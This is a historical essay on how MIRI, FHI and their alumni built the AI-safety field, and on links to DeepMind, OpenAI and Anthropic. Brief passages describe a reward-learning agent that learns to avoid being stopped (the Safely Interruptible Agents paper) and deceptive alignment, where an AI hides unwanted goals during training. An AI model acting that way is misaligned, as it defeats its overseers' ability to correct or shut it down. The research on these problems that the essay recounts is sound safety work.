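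In December 2009 Salamon opened the programme to applicants all year round. She asked for people who were capable, serious about being rational and passionate about reducing existential risk. She said brilliance at mathematics or philosophy would help, but so would management experience, legal training, extraversion, or being unlike the typical LessWrong reader. She urged people who doubted they were good enough to write anyway, because losing a good applicant would be worse than reading an extra application. Nineteen people emailed soon after the post went up, and a volunteer forwarded Salamon's call to SL4.

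Some replies came from very young adults, including an 18-year-old who had dropped out of school and asked which skills to learn to be useful in a few years. Salamon told him to practise weighing evidence fairly, learn programming or another subject that teaches good habits of thought, work on his people skills and get used to finishing things. She also asked him to email her, because in her experience people chose better paths when they talked them over. Such advice cost almost nothing and would not appear in MIRI's accounts as training.

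MIRI estimated that each fellow cost about $1,000 a month, including airfare. Its staff told GiveWell that the programme had almost paid for itself in donations. That may be true of the money, but it doesn't count the time that MIRI's few researchers spent with the fellows.

The fellowship also drifted away from AI risk. Jasen Murray, who ran it in its later period, used *Call for Volunteers* to look for people who could teach the fellows subjects like yoga and the Alexander technique, a method of improving posture and movement. Volunteers outside the house could find MIRI's goals unclear. A commenter on *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns* wrote that his first attempt at volunteering for Yudkowsky had ended badly, for outside and personal reasons, and that he hadn't seriously considered trying again, mostly because he didn't understand the institute's short-term goals.

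MIRI ended the fellows programme in March 2011 and replaced it that summer with a short "Rationality Minicamp" and a ten-week "Rationality Boot Camp". In its 2011 plan, MIRI proposed that a new organisation take over this teaching so that MIRI could concentrate on research, and in spring 2012 it announced the formal establishment of CFAR. Because CFAR's courses were about reasoning in general, they could attract people with no prior interest in AI, but much of the teaching may also have had no effect on AI risk.

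In the plan, MIRI also proposed a two-week summer programme for young people who had excelled in mathematics or computing competitions. It wanted to introduce them to decision theory and related research, let them try some of it, and perhaps hire the keenest later. CFAR later helped run a camp for gifted secondary-school pupils, the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition, with a broader curriculum than MIRI had proposed.

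MIRI's research workshops selected much more narrowly. The first lasted a week in November 2012. In *Greetings from The Executive Director*, Muehlhauser (2013) told supporters that Yudkowsky worked with 11 visiting researchers from North America and Europe at the second, in April 2013. Participants tackled open problems in logic and probability that MIRI thought relevant to AI systems that modify themselves. MIRI had held seven workshops by May 2014. In March of that year, it hired several researchers, including Soares, who became its executive director in 2015.

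In the summer of 2015, MIRI added six introductory workshops, each lasting three days. Three covered decision theory for agents whose reasoning others can predict, two covered how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved, and one covered how a system could trust a successor more intelligent than itself. Outsiders could now try the work for a weekend before deciding whether to pursue it. In July, MIRI and CFAR ran the three-week Summer Fellows Program, which the *Timeline* rates as relatively successful in recruiting staff for MIRI. The 2009 fellows had both built websites and drafted papers, but by 2015 MIRI was testing people on the particular mathematics it wanted them to do.

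### How FHI chose its researchers

In its first decade, FHI hired people into research jobs and waited to see how they did; it had no equivalent of the fellows' house. Bostrom told the journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, that he wanted "brainpower especially" and a willingness to work in areas without a settled method. Sandberg, one of his first three researchers, came from the same online transhumanist community as Bostrom. At his interview, Sandberg explained some neuroscience to the philosophy faculty's panel and mentioned that he could design websites.

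New researchers at FHI got contracts of two or three years. Sandberg explains that firing anyone at Oxford was practically impossible, so short contracts were the only way to part with people who turned out not to fit, and they let the institute take chances on unusual candidates. He thinks FHI offered extensions to perhaps 30% of the people it hired, a rough figure that covers the institute's whole life, not only the years before 2015. Some of the others will have taken what they learned to another organisation. Sandberg also believes that short contracts filtered out careerists and kept people who loved the work, though they presumably deterred some who loved it but needed a secure job.

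In exchange, researchers had unusual freedom. They had no compulsory teaching and few planning meetings, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in conventional journals. Bostrom compared them to jewels and wanted to build a setting for them, where they could work with as few distractions as possible.

FHI had less of this protection in its early years, when it depended on academic grants and outside faculty sat on its appointment panels. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers and 43 articles and book chapters, some of them written mainly to satisfy funders. University rules also made it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from outside philosophy, and sometimes prevented FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups.

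Protecting researchers from the university later caused problems for FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who left to run CSER, wrote that in his time the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The offences Ough lists are small, such as using Gmail for work and travelling without a risk assessment. But relations with the faculty worsened until the faculty froze FHI's hiring in 2020, and many junior researchers left. There were complaints inside FHI too. When Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned in 2021, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who put his own research ahead of the institute's relations with Oxford.

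FHI eventually decided that it needed to train people as well as select them. Its vacancies attracted plenty of interest, but staff often found applicants too attached to a narrow topic and not interested enough in connecting it with other people's topics. In 2018, they started the two-year Research Scholars Programme to train the kind of researcher they had been unable to find. People who joined before 2015 learned by working alongside Bostrom, Sandberg and their colleagues.

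### The writing and reach of *Superintelligence*

Much of that training took place around Bostrom's book, which he worked on for about five years. Attendees of the January 2011 conference could read an early manuscript. At FHI, a study group on artificial general intelligence discussed the work in progress, and its members wrote their own papers on questions that came up. Visitors joined the institute's other discussions. In May 2012, for example, the physicist David Deutsch and the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler met in the seminar room with Bostrom, Ord, Cotton-Barratt and the young researcher Owain Evans to discuss how to work out the limits of technological progress.

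Writing the book was therefore a way of finding collaborators as well as an attempt to reach the public. A researcher who visited Oxford in these years could read an unfinished argument, debate it with its author and leave with a question to work on. It is hard to say how many people did so, since seminars don't produce a list of participants as fellowships do.

*Superintelligence* came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States in September. It warned that creating superintelligent AI could be humanity's final act, for good or ill, and it became a bestseller. It reached people with far more influence than the typical LessWrong user. Elon Musk praised it publicly and later gave money to FHI, Bill Gates recommended it, and Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the subject. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations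 committee on the dangers of future technologies. FHI staff did not always welcome this much attention, because they found that press coverage took up their time and spread misunderstandings of their work.

*Superintelligence*, published by Oxford University Press in 2014, gave students who wanted to write a thesis on AI risk a book to show a supervisor. In 2010, they would have had mostly blog posts and a few papers.

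### How far did they intend to recruit?

MIRI meant to recruit people almost from the beginning. *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, Yudkowsky's appeal for money in late 2002, listed "building a Singularity movement" among the attainable first steps on which he had already made progress. MIRI had appointed a volunteer coordinator that September. In 2004 it announced Emerson's appointment and said he would try to cultivate a larger and more cohesive community with the resources to develop Friendly AI. In 2010 it added creating a research community to the mission on its tax return.

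Until 2011, MIRI had no strategic plan for carrying out these intentions. Muehlhauser arrived as an intern that April and became executive director in November. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (2011), he told supporters that he had spent more than a hundred hours writing the first plan with the rest of the staff. He later admitted that when he started he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate, because he could see the organisation from the inside and "it wasn't pretty".

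Two of the plan's three core strategies involved recruitment. As part of the research strategy, staff were to visit universities, get to know professors who taught suitable students, and look for talent at programming contests and the Math Olympiad. The other strategy was to "mobilize additional human capital" and other resources through LessWrong, the Summit, volunteers and movements with similar values. MIRI called the rationality community a critical source of funding and talent. It also hoped to find "the technical researchers we need" through Yudkowsky's books, much as he had proposed in 2003.

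If donations stayed level, MIRI planned to invite four to eight more research associates and expand its volunteer programme. With another $500,000, it would hire two full-time researchers, run the summer programme for competition winners, offer prizes for solving problems, bring in professors on sabbatical and hold workshops. Nearly all the activities on this longer list were ways of getting new people to work on MIRI's problems.

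In *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor*, a LessWrong user told Muehlhauser that essentially no academics believed MIRI was doing high-quality research, which would make it hard to find candidates through professors. Karnofsky had raised a similar doubt that February, saying he saw few achievements he would call impressive and could not tell whether MIRI had the right team. The criticism was fair, and it may help explain why MIRI made publishing more research one of its top priorities for 2011 and 2012. Better papers would also help with recruitment by making it easier to collaborate with talented researchers.

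MIRI soon replaced the plan. A note later added below *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), the announcement on MIRI's website, marks the plan as obsolete and directs readers to its 2013 priorities. Under those priorities, MIRI focused more on the mathematics of Friendly AI and cut back its public outreach. By then Singularity University had bought the Summit. Vassar, the president, had left in 2012 to co-found a medical research company, and Anissimov left in January 2013.

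In 2013 and 2014 MIRI also published 75 interviews with experts on AI and related subjects. In mid-2014 Muehlhauser shifted effort from the series to workshops and technical hiring because each new interview was adding less. By then MIRI mostly wanted to recruit mathematicians, whereas in 2011 it had also wanted donors, volunteers and critical thinkers.

The evidence for FHI is weaker. Sandberg writes that the institute's ethos favoured field-building, and that it tried to show that a neglected topic was worth studying, attract bright people to it and then let others take over. He wrote this in 2024, with hindsight. The goals FHI posted on its website over the years all concerned research and understanding, and none mentioned training. FHI seems to have wanted to start new fields and to have treated good researchers as the means of doing so.

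MIRI's staff were recruiting for a specific purpose. They told GiveWell in 2011 that "evangelism" would prepare the way for a team to build Friendly AI, a project that might eventually cost several million dollars a year. Salamon's invitation in 2009 had been broader, encouraging people to get in touch even if they wanted to reduce the risk later or in some other capacity. But careers at AI companies were not among the aims of the 2011 plan. They came up in the GiveWell interview only when Karnofsky questioned MIRI's credibility. The staff replied that Google's general AI team had hired a friend of the community and might soon hire another, and they presented this as a small sign that outsiders took them seriously.

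## Which researchers and research organisations came out of it?

Paul Christiano, a computer scientist, has probably had the most varied career of the researchers who passed through the early community. According to AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety, he co-founded the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition, the camp for gifted secondary-school pupils that CFAR helped run. The database AI Watch connects him with MIRI, FHI and AI Impacts, a small group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, but most of its entries are undated. By 2 May 2015, two years before he finished his doctorate, he was well enough known for Open Philanthropy (2015) to consult him in its investigation into the risks of AI. He thought then that faster progress might leave society less prepared for advanced AI, but advanced AI might help with other existential risks. He was very unsure whether speeding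 it up would do more harm or good.

Christiano told TIME that he had been thinking about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, for a long time before he joined OpenAI. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session in 2021, he named an old post on "approval-directed agents", AI systems that take whatever action their overseer would most approve of, as his favourite blog post. He added that he had learned a lot in the past six years, which suggests he wrote it around 2015. He also said that he still often used the procedure from Yudkowsky's essay on how to face an unwelcome possibility, and that he had found a number of the other essays interesting and entertaining. He doesn't sound like someone the Sequences converted, though they may have helped to gather the people he later worked with.

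Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. He later joined the US government's AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* lists him as the institute's head of AI safety, responsible for testing the most advanced models for abilities that matter to national security. The institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Christiano still advises. He also describes himself as ARC's executive director in MATS's *Paul Christiano*.

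In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, and became a member of its Safety and Security Committee. The foundation announced that in his government role he would stay out of all matters concerning OpenAI and all model evaluations.

Christiano's views have also changed. Asya Bergal (2019) interviewed him for AI Impacts, in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, as someone relatively hopeful about advanced AI. He disagreed with MIRI's researchers on several points and thought there wasn't yet good evidence for confident pessimism. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was now a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

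Ord argued for recruiting people early because they can later change what they work on. Critics replied that recruits mostly keep the ideas they joined with. Christiano has moved from theory to experiments, back to theory, and then to testing and oversight, but he is only one example and an unusually able researcher.

### FHI's researchers and Katja Grace

Stuart Armstrong's link to the early spending is easier to establish, because the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) hired him in 2011 to work on AI safety. He co-wrote a paper with Sandberg and Bostrom on how to confine an AI that only answers questions, and another with Bostrom and Carl Shulman on a race between rival AI developers. FHI lists both among its key papers. In 2014 he published a short popular book, *Smarter Than Us*. When Ough followed up on FHI's former staff, Armstrong was co-founder and chief mathematician of a start-up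 trying to develop fundamentally safe AI.

Even in his case, it is hard to tell which funding to credit. A photograph from January 2014 in Sandberg's history shows the team that studied insurance risk for Amlin, and the caption includes a "Stuart" and a "Sean", presumably Armstrong and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. If so, a reinsurance company was helping to employ two people who mattered to AI safety. The central estimate of $13m for early spending excludes Amlin's money. That is reasonable for measuring what donors spent on AI risk, but the estimate probably understates the cost of keeping these researchers in Oxford.

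Owain Evans attended FHI's seminar on the limits of technology in May 2012, but that alone wouldn't make him a direct alumnus, and his role before 2016 is less clear than Armstrong's. His later work at FHI is well documented, and includes publications on modelling how agents make decisions (2017) and on AI systems that do not lie (2021). Ough credits him and two research scholars with a test that major developers still use to check whether AI models give truthful answers. The scholars came through a programme that opened in 2018, so in this case someone from the early circle was training people whom later grants had brought in.

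Katja Grace came through MIRI. July 2015 notes of her conversation with the neuroengineer Steve Potter, in AI Impacts' *AI Timelines*, give MIRI as her affiliation. MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* announced her report on the 1975 Asilomar Conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. The report was a historical study of how people had handled an earlier risk, whereas MIRI's workshops were about mathematics. MIRI's staff page from 2017 or later listed her as a researcher for AI Impacts. In 2018 she was lead author, with Evans among her co-authors, of a survey that asked AI experts when machines would outperform people.

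For some of FHI's researchers, the early money paid for years of work but did little to create their interest in the subject. Eric Drexler was already famous for his ideas about nanotechnology. At FHI he wrote a long report, published in 2019, arguing that advanced AI should be thought of as a collection of services rather than a single agent. He still works on AI governance and strategy. Sandberg, already a transhumanist when FHI hired him in January 2006, stayed until it closed and has since joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research.

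Toby Ord was at FHI by 2007, but he published on cost-effectiveness in global health as late as 2013. Effective altruism, the movement he helped to found, was also at first mainly about poverty in developing countries. He then turned increasingly to existential risk, and in 2020 he published *The Precipice*, a book on the subject for general readers. He now works on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, which gave FHI its first grant.

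### People who left

Ben Goertzel, MIRI's director of research, left in 2010, and Michael Vassar, its president, left in 2012. Neither went on to a career in AI safety research.

The economist Carl Frey is a less clear-cut example, because he found a more promising question closely related to AI risk. His work with Michael Osborne on automation and jobs began in the Martin School's future-technology programme and continued at a separate Oxford programme on technology and employment, later renamed the Programme on the Future of Work.

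One researcher funded by the future-technology grant moved to another subject, but the programme also brought in Vincent Müller, a philosopher and organiser whom Sandberg credits with much of the success of FHI's AI conferences. He and Bostrom ran the survey of experts from which Ord took his dates for human-level AI.

These careers can't be used to calculate a success rate, because people remember the participants who became prominent. A fellow who spent the summer of 2009 in Santa Clara and then went back to ordinary programming would have left little record. FHI also hired on short contracts and did not extend most of them, so many people left for careers that these examples don't cover.

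### The organisations they founded

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) has the most direct connection to early spending, because Ó hÉigeartaigh went from FHI to run it. Sandberg calls him instrumental in establishing the centre. The two institutes remained close, and in September 2014 people from both were in Berlin together after a biosecurity workshop at the German Foreign Ministry.

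FHI had hired him to run an office. His salary would normally count as overhead, but hiring him may have helped the field as much as hiring a researcher. Sandberg says that FHI's best operations staff usually joined in the discussions and helped to write papers, and he advises anyone starting a similar institute to hire curious people for such jobs. Others, including Tallinn, also helped to create CSER and could presumably have found another director, but FHI supplied one who already knew how to keep an unusual institute running inside an old university.

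AI Impacts also dates from the early period, but both FHI and MIRI have a claim to it. Ough says Grace, Evans and others began the project, and presents it as a product of FHI. The 2015 notes give Grace's affiliation as MIRI, and AI Watch also connects Christiano with the project. All of this could be true of a small project among friends, but including AI Impacts in both FHI's and MIRI's achievements would count it twice.

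The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is mainly a product of later grants. Allan Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 to start a programme on how governments and companies should manage AI, because solving the technical problem would not ensure that anybody used the solution. Open Philanthropy made the first of its two large grants to FHI that same year. Dafoe's programme became the institute's biggest team, and in 2021 it left the university to escape the philosophy faculty's restrictions. Sandberg says it has been a great success since then.

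Early donors had paid for the institute where GovAI developed, whose director had written a book that made AI risk a respectable subject. This helped the new programme and the people who wanted to join it. One of them, Carrick Flynn, had a law degree from Yale and began by volunteering for the lowest-level office work. But Dafoe's researchers were not direct alumni, later money paid for most of their work, and the programme might well have found another host. Early spending therefore deserves some of the credit for where GovAI began, but much less for its later work.

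ARC has a different history, since its connection to the early community runs through one man, Christiano. In 2021 he expected to hire about two researchers that year and then double ARC's size every year or two. He wanted to start with theory, looking for training methods that companies could adopt immediately and that would still work on more powerful systems. He wasn't sure whether ARC should then expand the theory group or branch out.

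METR began as ARC Evals, an ARC project that tested what AI models could do, and later became a separate organisation. Christiano was a technical adviser to METR and a member of its board, but METR's page *Paul Christiano* states that he is no longer affiliated with it, so METR no longer has its link to the early community.

Christiano had worked at OpenAI for four years by the time he founded ARC. METR counts as a return on early spending only if that spending made a difference to Christiano's career, ARC would not have existed without him, and nobody else would have started a similar testing group. The second condition seems nearly certain, and the other two are debatable. If, for illustration, each of those two has an even chance of being true, there is about a one-in-four chance that the early donors made the difference. This is a large return if METR is valuable, though much smaller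 than a family tree of organisations would suggest.

Some successors had more casual beginnings. Sandberg says that he and Peter Eckersley, a research associate at FHI, started the AI Objectives Institute while putting off work on a joint paper. Their conversation would not have appeared in any budget for training or field-building. The institute held a joint meeting with FHI in November 2021.

### Marius Hobbhahn and Ryan Kidd

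Somebody handed Marius Hobbhahn a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015. He counts as a second-generation entrant because he had no job, grant or programme place from FHI or MIRI, although the early period had not quite ended. He studied cognitive science alongside a computer science degree, then took a master's and a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for work on AI safety.

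He began that work seven years after he got the book. In 2022 he did some safety research on the side, with a charitable grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. He then paused his doctorate and in early 2023 joined MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. There he concluded that the biggest problem was deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training to hide goals its makers would reject. Nobody seemed to be testing models for it, so he founded Apollo Research to do so, and he still runs it.

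Ryan Kidd read LessWrong and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel at school, before he thought powerful AI might come soon. They had no visible effect on his career at the time. He then did a doctorate in physics at the University of Queensland, where he helped run an effective altruism group. Around 2020 he came across the idea of near-term AI again through that movement. He had moved from climate activism to modelling nuclear winter, and reading *The Precipice* shifted his interest to AI.

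Kidd took an introductory course on AI safety and applied to FHI, which turned him down and may already have been unable to hire freely. He took part in the MATS pilot and then its research phase. In 2022 he attended a workshop in Berkeley, where he met several future colleagues. While still a MATS participant, he sent one of the organisers a document on how he would improve the programme. The organisers invited him to join them, and he has led MATS with Christian Smith since late 2022. Hobbhahn arrived a few months later.

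In both stories the early community supplied something to read. Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's salaries had already paid for the writing of the novel and *Superintelligence*, and each further copy cost almost nothing. Later money paid for nearly everything that turned a reader into a researcher: Hobbhahn's grant, the workshop and the training programme. *The Precipice* falls between early and later funding, because Ord was a direct alumnus but his book came out three years after Open Philanthropy began paying for much of FHI's work.

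The long delays make early spending hard to judge. An evaluator who met Hobbhahn in 2018 would have found a student interested in AI, and Kidd's reading would have looked like a complete failure as late as 2019. The reading may also have done little. Kidd credits his change of direction to later influences, and somebody else might have introduced Hobbhahn to AI risk a year or two later.

Both men told their stories to a grantmaker who was collecting examples of successful careers to argue for more field-building. Her sample did not include people who enjoyed the same books but went into unrelated careers.

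### The end of FHI

FHI lost most of its ability to recruit while its subject was becoming popular. According to FHI's closing statement, the faculty froze hiring and fundraising from 2020. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and says the institute could sometimes negotiate an exception. All the former staff he spoke to believed the purpose was to stifle their work. The university sent him a general statement about reviewing its academic structures, and the faculty's chair declined to comment, so the university's side of the dispute is mostly missing.

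Open Philanthropy's £13.3m grant was the largest donation in the faculty's history, but FHI left a large part of it unspent. Early in the pandemic, Jan Kulveit led an FHI project that forecast the spread of the virus. A donor offered money to extend the forecasts to the whole world, but FHI would have had to hire outside software engineers through the university, and the extension never happened. FHI needed 308 emails to get one small grant into its account after the donor and the university had both approved it. By June 2022 the staff had shrunk from about 40 to the number FHI had employed in 2017.

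The institute's next setback came in January 2023, when Bostrom published, with an apology, a 1996 email in which he had made a racist claim about intelligence. A critic had found the email and was about to release it. The university suspended him and forbade him to contact his colleagues. Staff could not find out what would happen to the institute, because the university would discuss it only with Bostrom, the director. In August the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and that it accepted his apology as sincere.

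FHI's senior staff considered several solutions: joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics department, leaving the university, or appointing a chief executive so that Bostrom could concentrate on research. They were reluctant to give up the connection with Oxford, though GovAI had already left and survived. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Bostrom said the university's reason was that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute. He wished he had closed it himself in 2019 or 2020.

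Conflict with the faculty was not inevitable. Ough notes that the Global Priorities Institute, another young group with very broad interests, managed to work within the same faculty. He describes the institute as less zany than FHI and its work as easier for other academics to recognise as scholarship.

### How long did people and institutions last?

FHI began as a three-year project and lasted nineteen years, but it could hire freely for only about fifteen of them. Ord worked on its research questions for almost as long as it was open, and he, Armstrong, Drexler and Sandberg continued after it closed. The junior researchers who left during the hiring freeze have, in Sandberg's words, "gone on to great things". He thinks their departures severely reduced the institute but also gave it a network of alumni and new non-profits.

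MIRI is older than FHI and still operating, so institutions do not always end before their people's careers do. It has lasted by changing its work and its leaders. In 2005, its donors were funding an effort to build a benevolent AI. After an early period of conferences and openly published mathematics, it adopted a policy in 2018 of keeping much of its research private, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Malo Bourgon became chief executive in 2023, when Soares moved to the presidency. In 2024 MIRI started a team to study the technical side of AI policy, and it now advises on regulation.

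Later donors made this possible. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75m in 2017 and $7.7m over two years in 2020, and MIRI also received gifts from people who had made money in cryptocurrency. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* dates Open Philanthropy's decision to make AI safety a focus area to 2016, just after the early period. FHI's alumni also depended on new money. They took their knowledge with them when they left, but each still needed an employer, and some of them might have had to work on something else without the Oxford Martin School, the Mimir Center or investors in a start-up.

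In FHI's own account of what it did well, Sandberg thinks its main strength was a willingness to work on subjects before they became fashionable and to stay with them until others took an interest. He gives recruitment less emphasis. Long-term funding with few restrictions was therefore worth more to FHI than large sums, a view supported by the fact that it did not spend all of its 2018 grant. Sandberg also praises the mix of disciplines.

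Sandberg is just as direct about FHI's failures. It did not put enough effort into university politics and its relations with the faculty, and it several times misjudged how other parts of the university would take what it wrote to them. It also outgrew its informal way of working and was slow to find a better one. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Cotton-Barratt found similar faults, which makes Sandberg's criticism more convincing than his praise. He thinks FHI could have achieved far more than it did.

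He writes proudly that FHI had "great fitness in propagating successors", but cautions that many of them have different goals from FHI's. He adds that the institute was seldom the only early group working on its subjects, and that its outside associates often did most of the work of building the new fields. Many of those associates never drew a salary from FHI, and some of their work would have gone ahead with other funding.

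## How did it shape the safety teams at AI companies?

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had contact with the early AI risk community before they had many products. Some of their founders shared the community's concerns, some of its donors invested in the companies, and the companies hired people who had worked with it. Of these links, only hiring puts people directly on safety teams. An investor can help start a company without affecting its safety staff's work, and a company can hire good safety staff even if its founders became concerned about AI risk independently of the community.

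### DeepMind

Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, had the closest ties. In his doctoral thesis he proposed a formal definition of machine intelligence, and the Canadian Singularity Institute gave him a research prize for it, according to TEDAI's conference biography, *Shane Legg*. When the founders needed money, Legg took Hassabis to the 2010 Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Peter Thiel. The Substack essay *Book Review* retells this story from *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind. Thiel invested in the company in 2010.

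Thiel already admired Yudkowsky's work and had offered MIRI money as early as the winter of 2005–06. Early spending had therefore helped build the relationship that made the introduction possible. But Thiel was investing in a company that aimed to build general AI, and the introduction did not by itself fund any safety work.

Jaan Tallinn's investment fund joined DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. Some accounts name him alongside Thiel as one of its original backers, but Tallinn has corrected this, saying that his fund took no part in the first round.

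Hassabis seems to have reached his view of the danger independently. A longer *Book review* of Mallaby's history, on LessWrong, quotes Mallaby as saying that Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd". He did share one of that crowd's assumptions, that superintelligence would be safest if a single project built it without rivals. He imagined elite scientists working in a secluded research centre, an idea Mallaby traces to the Manhattan Project and to *Ender's Game*, a science fiction novel about a gifted boy who trains in space to fight aliens. DeepMind already existed when Hassabis spoke at FHI's conference in January 2011, so the talk is evidence of contact but not of where he got his ideas.

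The first investors did not stay influential for long. By late 2012 Thiel had decided that DeepMind was too expensive and too mainstream for him to invest more. The founders ran short of money and sold the company to Google in 2014. Suleyman pushed hardest for Google to accept an ethics and safety oversight board, though he had no known connection to MIRI or FHI.

DeepMind's safety team began small. Farquhar estimates that perhaps three people were working full-time on safety across all AI companies in 2015. In 2016, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI published *Safely Interruptible Agents*, about how a system that learns from rewards may learn to avoid being stopped by a person, because being stopped can reduce its reward. Orseau and Armstrong showed that some standard learning methods don't have this problem and that others need only a small change.

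Sandberg counts the paper among FHI's work on controlling AI. He adds that FHI's researchers had started publishing at AI conferences partly because practitioners doubted there was any real science in AI safety. Writing a paper with someone at DeepMind was a good way to address that doubt.

Legg leads DeepMind's Technical AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety team, according to TEDAI. He therefore connects the Summit, the founding of the company and its safety staff. But he was writing about machine intelligence before he met Thiel, and he might well have become interested in safety without MIRI.

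### OpenAI

Two of OpenAI's founders, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, had praised *Superintelligence* before they started the company in December 2015. Musk was interested in the subject before the book came out. He had already invested in DeepMind and had tried to buy it in early 2014, months before publication. The book may have strengthened his existing worry and given him and Altman a shared way of talking about it.

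In Mallaby's account, as the LessWrong *Book review* describes it, personal rivalry mattered at least as much. Musk reacted badly when Larry Page, Google's co-founder, called it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. A year after Google bought DeepMind, Musk was still bitter that DeepMind's founders had turned him down. DeepMind then invited him and the investor Reid Hoffman to a meeting of its safety board at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. They heard DeepMind's plans and later backed a competitor. Hassabis felt that they had double-crossed him, and his attempt at outside oversight had helped to end the single project he hoped for.

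The early community had a clearer influence on OpenAI's safety staff. Timelines Wiki dates the growth of OpenAI's safety work to 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared. The paper described the danger as problems that machine-learning researchers could run experiments on, and its authors included Dario Amodei, then at Google, and Paul Christiano. Amodei moved to OpenAI and led its safety research. Christiano, who had helped found the early community's camp for gifted pupils, joined him in 2017.

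Amodei is harder to classify. He doesn't seem to have held a job, grant or programme place at MIRI or FHI before the end of 2015. The journalist Karen Hao, in *Empire of AI* (2025), describes his safety project at OpenAI as in line with what *Superintelligence* had suggested. That would make him at most a second-generation entrant, but he could also have come to the problem through machine learning.

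In June 2017 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues published a method for training an AI system when nobody can write down exactly what it should do. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the system trains to get a high score from that model. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback. The system learned Atari games and simulated robot movements with human feedback on less than 1% of what it did.

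The early experiments were simple ones, such as teaching a simulated figure to do a backflip. Amodei wanted a system that people could talk to about their values, which required a language model. OpenAI already had a small one, GPT-1, developed by Alec Radford, who was not part of the safety group. It was too weak to hold a conversation, so Amodei's safety researchers joined Radford in training larger models, up to GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). From then on, OpenAI's safety team was also one of the groups doing the most to make its models more capable.

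### Anthropic

Anthropic's founders came mainly from OpenAI. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela left in late 2020 or early 2021 with several colleagues. Tom Brown, Benjamin Mann, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had worked on GPT-3 or the research behind it. Kaplan, a physicist who had worked part-time at OpenAI, was Dario's friend and former roommate. Jack Clark had been OpenAI's policy director, and Chris Olah studied how neural networks work internally.

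None of them appears to be a direct alumnus of MIRI or FHI, though FHI later worked with two of them. Clark and Amodei helped write a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI that, according to Sandberg, grew out of an FHI workshop held the year before. By then both men were at OpenAI, so FHI was working with people already in the field.

The early community had much stronger links to Anthropic's first investors. Tallinn, who also funds AI safety work, and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and Open Philanthropy's main donor, invested in the first round. So did Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who came from outside that community. Sam Bankman-Fried's company FTX invested later, paying $500m for non-voting shares, though it is often listed with the first investors.

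People from the early community also helped oversee Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director until 2015, sat on Anthropic's board until about 2024. In 2023 Christiano joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of the board. Both are direct alumni, but neither was on the company's safety staff.

Later recruits came from the organisations that followed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worked full-time at Open Philanthropy from the beginning of 2019, then moved to Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude, and the written principles behind it. Early donors may have helped create the field, but Open Philanthropy, which paid him for more than six years, has a much better claim to have made his career in it possible.

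### What moves with a researcher

Jan Leike has worked on safety at all three companies. He did his doctorate in Australia under Marcus Hutter, who had also supervised Legg, so there was an academic route into the subject alongside MIRI and FHI. He was at DeepMind when he and Legg co-wrote the 2017 paper on human feedback with Christiano, Amodei and Brown. Sandberg's history includes a photograph of him at a discussion of AI safety at FHI in January 2018, and a 2021 paper he published with Allan Dafoe and others. He clearly had ties to FHI, though both of these date from after 2015.

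Leike joined OpenAI in 2021 to lead its alignment work. In 2023 OpenAI put him and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, in charge of a new "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control systems more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Leike resigned in May 2024, saying that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to new products. OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike went to Anthropic to do similar work.

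Leike could take his knowledge of training with human feedback and his choice of problems with him, and he could try to persuade colleagues to follow. The models, the computers and the authority to delay a release stayed with OpenAI. OpenAI could also keep using human feedback, because Leike and his co-authors had published the method seven years earlier. When a company's best safety researcher leaves, it therefore loses the work he would have done next, even though it can still use what he finished.

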